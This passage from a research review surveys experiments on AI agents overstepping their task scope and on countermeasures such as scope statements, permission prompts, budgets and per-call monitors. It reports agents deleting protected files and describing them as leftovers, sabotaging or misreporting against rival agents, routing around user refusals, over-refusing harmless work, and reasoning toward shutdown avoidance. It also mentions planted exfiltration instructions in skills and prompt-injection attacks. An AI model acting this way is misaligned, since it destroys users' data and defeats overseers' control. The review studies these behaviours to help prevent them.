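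Training against data loss seems to reduce data loss without teaching a model to respect the scope of its task more generally. According to eido-askayo's (2026) summary, OpenAI compared models on internal coding work and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking, with nearly all of the difference in low-severity behaviour. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, attributes the result partly to a greater willingness to take aggressive actions but still counts it as backsliding. GPT-5.6 Sol then did worse than GPT-5.5 in a similar comparison.

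None of these tests counts how many files the agents read, so they can't show whether the training narrowed exploration. There is no obvious reason it would have, since an agent can read a user's edits repeatedly without undoing them.

### Learning to check before acting

A more general approach is to train the agent to consider safety before it acts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MOSAIC. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can then write a separate safety check, covering questions such as whether the action could cause harm, change permissions or be undone. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusing is a tool call that ends the run and records a reason, so training can reinforce it like any other action.

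The reward is

R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len.

To calculate r_align, the model attempts a task four times, and another language model compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, for a maximum of 3. r_fmt gives up to 2 points for correct formatting. The length penalty p_len is zero for turns of up to 400 tokens and then rises steadily, reaching 0.5 at 600. Because the penalty depends only on the length of each turn, an agent could make any number of short calls without incurring it.

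If a grader scores each attempt separately and rates all four acceptable, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Comparing the attempts in pairs can still favour the one that took fewer risks.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on tasks unlike their training tasks. The harm score measures how far an agent gets with malicious requests. The attack column shows how often malicious instructions inserted into the prompt succeeded.

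| Model | Harm score | Refused harmless tasks | Attack succeeded | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 84% → 79% |

The effect depended on how the model behaved before training. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, while Phi-4, which had refused nearly half of the harmless tasks, became more useful and less safe. Most of these results come from single training runs. When the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B six times, its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, so the small changes in the table could be due to chance.

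The safety check seems to matter for some models. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 87 percent of harmful tasks with the check and 59 percent without it. But Qwen3-4B used the check on only 0.1 percent of turns after training and still became harder to attack, so a model can apparently learn caution without a separate safety step.

Most of these tests involve malicious requests or planted instructions, so they are quite different from cases where an agent reads too much while doing a legitimate task. The test closest to ordinary overreach measures whether agents leak private information while using tools. Among responses judged helpful, leakage fell from 48 to 37 percent for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 42 to 41 percent for Phi-4, whose responses also became less helpful.

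An explicit way to stop could also help an agent that would otherwise keep widening its search after a source fails. But MOSAIC's refusal action is for unsafe tasks, and the researchers didn't test it on harmless but impossible tasks.

### Does training on checkable tasks raise resource-seeking?

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. If resources help with most goals, training a model to pursue goals more effectively might also make it more inclined to seek resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for a related trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training.

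The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios. A scenario might describe a job and an obstacle and ask the model what it would do. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed reasoning associated with goals such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. The share of answers that did so changed as follows:

- 25.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning,
- 38.2 percent after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers,
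- 46.1 percent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, the highest point, and
- 11.8 percent at the end.

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that this behaviour rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell. In their figures, however, most of the rise seems to have come before reinforcement learning. The average rate across the eight copies from steps 50 to 350 is 38.3 percent, almost the same as after preference training. The rate at step 200 is higher than at neighbouring steps, but with 76 scenarios each answer changes the rate by 1.3 points, and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers at that step.

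The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, such reasoning disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three others. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which may complicate the comparison. If the later copies reasoned at greater length, more of their answers may have hit the limit before reaching a plan that a judge could object to.

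The study found no evidence that training on checkable tasks steadily raises this kind of reasoning. It can't settle the question about resources, because the scenarios have no separate category for acquiring them and the model only wrote answers. An agent may describe a cautious plan and then use a stray password when it gets stuck. Extra access also would not have helped with most of the training problems. Reinforcement learning on long tasks in a real file system, where a password sometimes does help, could have a different effect.

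### Successive commercial models

Successive commercial models can differ in several ways at once, so comparing them is weak evidence of what any one kind of training does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work, but a scope penalty, more training on blocked tasks or different instructions could each produce such a drop.

A developer could isolate the effect of a penalty for out-of-scope actions by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without. The developer could then count the distinct files each copy opened and, separately, its out-of-scope actions. Comparing these counts would show whether the penalty made the agent search less or only made it more careful about where it searched.

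## Which instructions and tool settings narrow exploration?

Most companies that use agents can't retrain the model, but they can change its prompt, tools and permissions. Such a change might reduce the number of steps an agent takes, the number of distinct things it touches, or the number of harmful touches, but reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, in the five-file folder from Qu and colleagues' tests, one short command can delete both the rubbish and the only copy of a live system's passwords, so a limit on steps would not protect the passwords.

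### Writing the scope into the prompt

Qu and colleagues tested the simplest measure, telling the agent what it may do. They wrote two versions of each of 76 coding scenarios, identical except that one included a block of text headed "Scope of consent". They ran Claude Code on both versions with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
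|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, 13 scenarios produced an overeager run only when the statement was missing, and none did only when it was present. If the statement had no effect, the chance of all 13 falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)^13, or about 1 in 4,000, so the statement almost certainly caused the drop in overeager runs. This also counts against a foraging model with no term for permission, which predicts that stating a limit has no effect.

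The typical size of the effect is unclear. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand for a pilot, and MiniMax's rate without the statement was 6.6 percent under one random seed and 21.1 percent under another. Their main benchmark has 500 scenarios, generated by varying the wording, files, distractions and stated limits of 101 originals. An agent can complete every task without going out of scope. They tested 15 pairings of four coding harnesses with six models in about 7,500 runs.

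In this larger set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated limits, 12.2 percent where a README file hinted at them, and 11.8 percent where an explicit notice named what was out of scope. Differences this small could be due to chance. Stating the limits may matter a lot in some tasks and very little in most, or the notices may have been weaker than the consent blocks.

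An explicit notice can also fail completely. In one scenario with such a notice, GLM-4.6 in OpenHands deleted a folder containing a README marked "do not delete" and a database file that the company needed for compliance. The agent described the folder as temporary leftovers.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was casually asked to tidy up the five-file folder, without the scope statement, it deleted everything. The automatic completion check still passed because the two rubbish files were gone. A statement listing those two files would have made the limit clear, but a user who could write that list would have little need for an agent to identify the rubbish. A general instruction, such as to delete nothing that exists in only one copy, is more realistic.

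Qu and colleagues conclude that agents given a scope statement stop inferring limits and match the statement's wording, but their experiment doesn't establish this. An agent that reasoned carefully about limits would also overstep less once it had better information. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three models written policies that determined when to act and when to ask. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case) was at least 97 percent, even when the facts were reworded. Those models seem to have applied the meaning of the rules, at least in short cases.

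Either way, Qu and colleagues are right to warn that a benchmark that spells out the scope will make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use. An agent that behaves well when a prompt lists every limit may still overstep when the prompt lists none.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how coding agents behave as instructions become vaguer. They wrote 69 routine system administration tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release, and 32 prompts for each task. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across a task's prompts, but the prompts varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Five pairings of models and harnesses attempted the tasks without human approval.

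Agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of runs, depending on the pairing. The paper's headline figure of 55.8 to 67.8 percent covers only runs in which the agent acted. The table shows how often agents that acted did exactly what the task required.

| What the prompt varied | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
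| The intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| The possible damage | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When a prompt mentioned "the old one" and several items matched, agents usually picked a plausible candidate and acted on it. Naming the exact target is therefore an easy and effective measure, but it isn't sufficient. 31.4 percent of the actions on a fully named target still exceeded the scope, for instance because the agent used a broader command than the task needed.

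Signs that a mistake would be serious had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent on shared ones. Most of the models were small, and the strongest current ones may be more careful, but these results give users no reason to rely on an agent to notice that it is working on a live system.

### Budgets and prices

Telling an agent that tools are expensive and asking it to use them sparingly can reduce the number of calls it makes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using tasks that ranged from sums a model can do unaided to questions it can't answer without a tool.

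Some models then dropped necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. On tasks of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B made 0.86 fewer calls per task and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. On hard tasks, it lost about two and a half times as much accuracy for each call dropped as on easy ones. Llama 3.3 70B, however, made fewer calls at every difficulty level with almost no loss of accuracy. A gentler instruction to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect.

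Sun and colleagues could predict quite accurately from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. They used the prediction to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as a statement that it could answer directly. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

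Limiting the number of calls also doesn't improve an agent's choice of calls. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to describe people, places and other things, with web search available. It searched the web for 32 percent of the questions and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Searching for the 39 percent of questions where it would have helped, which could be identified only in hindsight, would have raised the score to 0.94.

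A stated budget may not change how many calls an agent makes. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Both budgets were well above what it used, so this doesn't show how it would respond to a tight one. But in the experiment with the failing library, some small models kept searching until they reached their stated limit, so a larger stated budget made their runs longer.

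Like a per-call penalty in training, a stated budget or price also treats a public web page and a colleague's mailbox alike.

### Asking before acting

In their benchmark, Qu and colleagues found large differences between harnesses. The table shows the share of overeager runs for the three models tested in all four harnesses.

| Harness | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed |
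|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12.8% | 11.8% | 27.7% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 13.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 13.1% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands, 0.2 to 4.5 percent, to its design, which they say asks before continuing. They describe the other three harnesses, which had rates of 5.4 to 27.7 percent, as permissive. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, so its agents didn't stay in scope by doing less work.

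This explanation is doubtful, though, because the researchers had switched off the confirmation prompts, including those in OpenHands, so no person was approving or refusing actions. The agents could still choose to stop and ask, but the published results don't show how often they did. In the later SNARE tests, OpenHands had the highest average overeager rate of the four harnesses, so whatever kept its rate low in the first benchmark did not carry over.

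Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses. It asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex and 10.5 percent in OpenCode, yet it overstepped about equally often, in 32.6 and 32.2 percent of runs. It completed fewer tasks correctly in Codex, 15.5 percent compared with 25.3 percent. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and silent stops rather than harmful actions. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, agents that asked questions went out of scope less often. Asking probably helps only if the agent does it when it is about to make a mistake.

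*DelegationBench* tests models on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario proposes one action, and the model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the model to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario moves a small image to the bin, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the image permanently. Three computer science students judged what the model should do.

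The table shows four of the ten models. Acting too freely means acting where most of the students would have stopped, and stopping needlessly means stopping where most of them would have acted.

| Model | Acted too freely | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

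Needless stops add up quickly because most actions in ordinary work are harmless. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 50 deserve a check. At Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rates, it would stop for 40 of those 50, but also for about 276 of the other 950, so only 13 percent of its interruptions would be worthwhile. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, it would stop less often, about 207 times, but 27 of the 50 risky actions would go ahead unchecked. The students often disagreed, so some of the "needless" stops are debatable.

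Agreeing with people on average doesn't show that a model responds to the details that matter. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that checks for certain risky words and phrases, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 percent), while the models' choices shifted in the intended direction in 46 to 71 percent of them.

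All ten models also asked less often when carrying out a task themselves than when judging a proposed action. On the same 48 scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of cases when judging, but in only 4.2 percent when doing the task with tools. The two set-ups differed in several ways, and the version with tools never mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model which says it would ask will do so in practice.

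### What people do with the questions

Asking the user for permission protects them only if they sometimes refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

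| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The screening model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a participant had approved every one that went ahead. The standing rules let participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

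The third group's poor result is less certain than it looks in the table, because Yan recruited some of its members separately to make the group large enough. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. But approval is common in real use too, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often out of fatigue with hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. But users can turn on automatic approval and still pay attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

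When a user refuses an agent's request, the agent may look for another route to the same goal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Agents similarly widen their search when a source fails. For a refusal to hold, the harness has to apply it to whatever the user wants to protect, not just to one command.

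### Removing options and checking calls

A developer can also change which actions an agent sees. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) put two agents built on the same model on a shared system and gave each a software release to finish. The system allowed either agent to cancel the other's jobs, but written assignments made each responsible only for its own. Kanchi varied whether the list of suggested actions included interfering with the other agent, whether the list stated the consequence of interfering, and whether the agents were rewarded for beating each other.

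When the list of options left out interfering, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 never interfered in 624 runs, although they still had the tool to do it. When the list included the action and its payoff, and the agents were competing, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 48. What an agent sees as an option evidently strongly affects what it does, even when its permissions stay the same.

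Leaving an action off the list doesn't always prevent interference. In a smaller test in another environment, GLM-5 interfered once in ten runs with the action unlisted, according to Kanchi's table. The experiment can't show how the shorter list affects task success, because the agent that started behind never finished its own release under any condition. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of their combined 100 runs, whether or not the action was listed.

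Kanchi then tested a stronger measure, a rule-based monitor that checks every call before it runs. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident by a deadline, and both could finish in time if neither interfered with the other. The monitor compared each call with the written assignments and refused any that would have changed the other agent's incident.

| Model | Runs with interference: no monitor | With monitor | Other agent missed its deadline: no monitor | With monitor |
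|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 of 40 | 0 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 of 40 | 0 | 15 of 40 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 14 of 40 | 0 |

The monitor was bound to stop all interference, because it refuses exactly the actions the test counts as interference. It also made the agents more successful, which is more informative. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 runs for every model, up from 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek. Kanchi also tried using a small language model to judge each call, which worked almost as well but needed 10 to 30 extra model calls per run.

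The monitor refuses any action that the system permits but that is not assigned to the agent. An agent could still cause harm through its assigned actions by exaggerating the severity of its own incident to push the other agent's out of the queue. In one run with the language model judge, this made the other agent miss its deadline. Catching the exaggeration would require checking whether the report is true, rather than whose incident it concerns.

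The monitor also depends on a written record of who is responsible for what. Such a record is feasible for incidents and software releases, but tasks like those of Ji and colleagues, where the user hasn't specified the target, have no assignment to enforce.

One way to limit an agent's actions is to work out what each request needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, did this for agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts. One skill for graphing the user's working hours also included instructions to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them to an outside recipient. The researchers rewrote such skills to run these actions only when the user's task required them. This removed 88.6 percent of the excess actions, and the agents still completed every legitimate task tested. Nearly one in ten of the 68,312 skills they examined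 contained actions of this kind, so some overreach comes from instructions that users install without reading.

### What each measure narrows

The table compares the measures by what researchers have found, including results from earlier experiments on stopping rules and step limits.

| Measure | Steps | Harmful touches | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the scope | Not reported | Large drop in matched prompts, little difference in varied ones | Not reported separately |
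| Naming the exact target | Not reported | Large drop | Rose |
| Stating a budget or price | Fewer for some models, more for others | Not tested | Fell for some models, rose for others |
| Requiring approval | Not reported | People blocked 40 to 60 percent | Nearly all required actions went ahead |
| Leaving an action off the list | Not reported | None in the main test | Could not be measured |
| Checking each call against an assignment | Not reported | Stopped interference, but not misreporting | Rose |
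| Enforcing a stop | Fewer | Few prevented unless the limit was very low | Rose on a failing library, but low limits cut short other successful runs |

The table does not show how many distinct things agents touched, because none of these experiments counted them. The closest evidence is from Xu and colleagues, who found that coding agents read more widely when they had a search tool that takes ordinary-language queries. Removing such a tool might narrow exploration again, with little effect on the number of bugs fixed. In the experiments in the table, agents may have overstepped less while reading just as widely.

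As with the planner-executor harness, a drop in harmful touches means little if the agent also finishes fewer tasks. The check on each call has the best evidence for reducing harmful touches while preserving task completion, though only in simulated settings with clear assignments.

In the five-file folder, asking the user to confirm the deletion would save the passwords if the user were told that ".env.old" holds the only copy, but probably not if the prompt showed only the delete command. A check that blocked deletion of any hidden configuration file would save them even if neither the user nor the agent knew what the file contained, but the user would have to remove unneeded files of that kind by hand.
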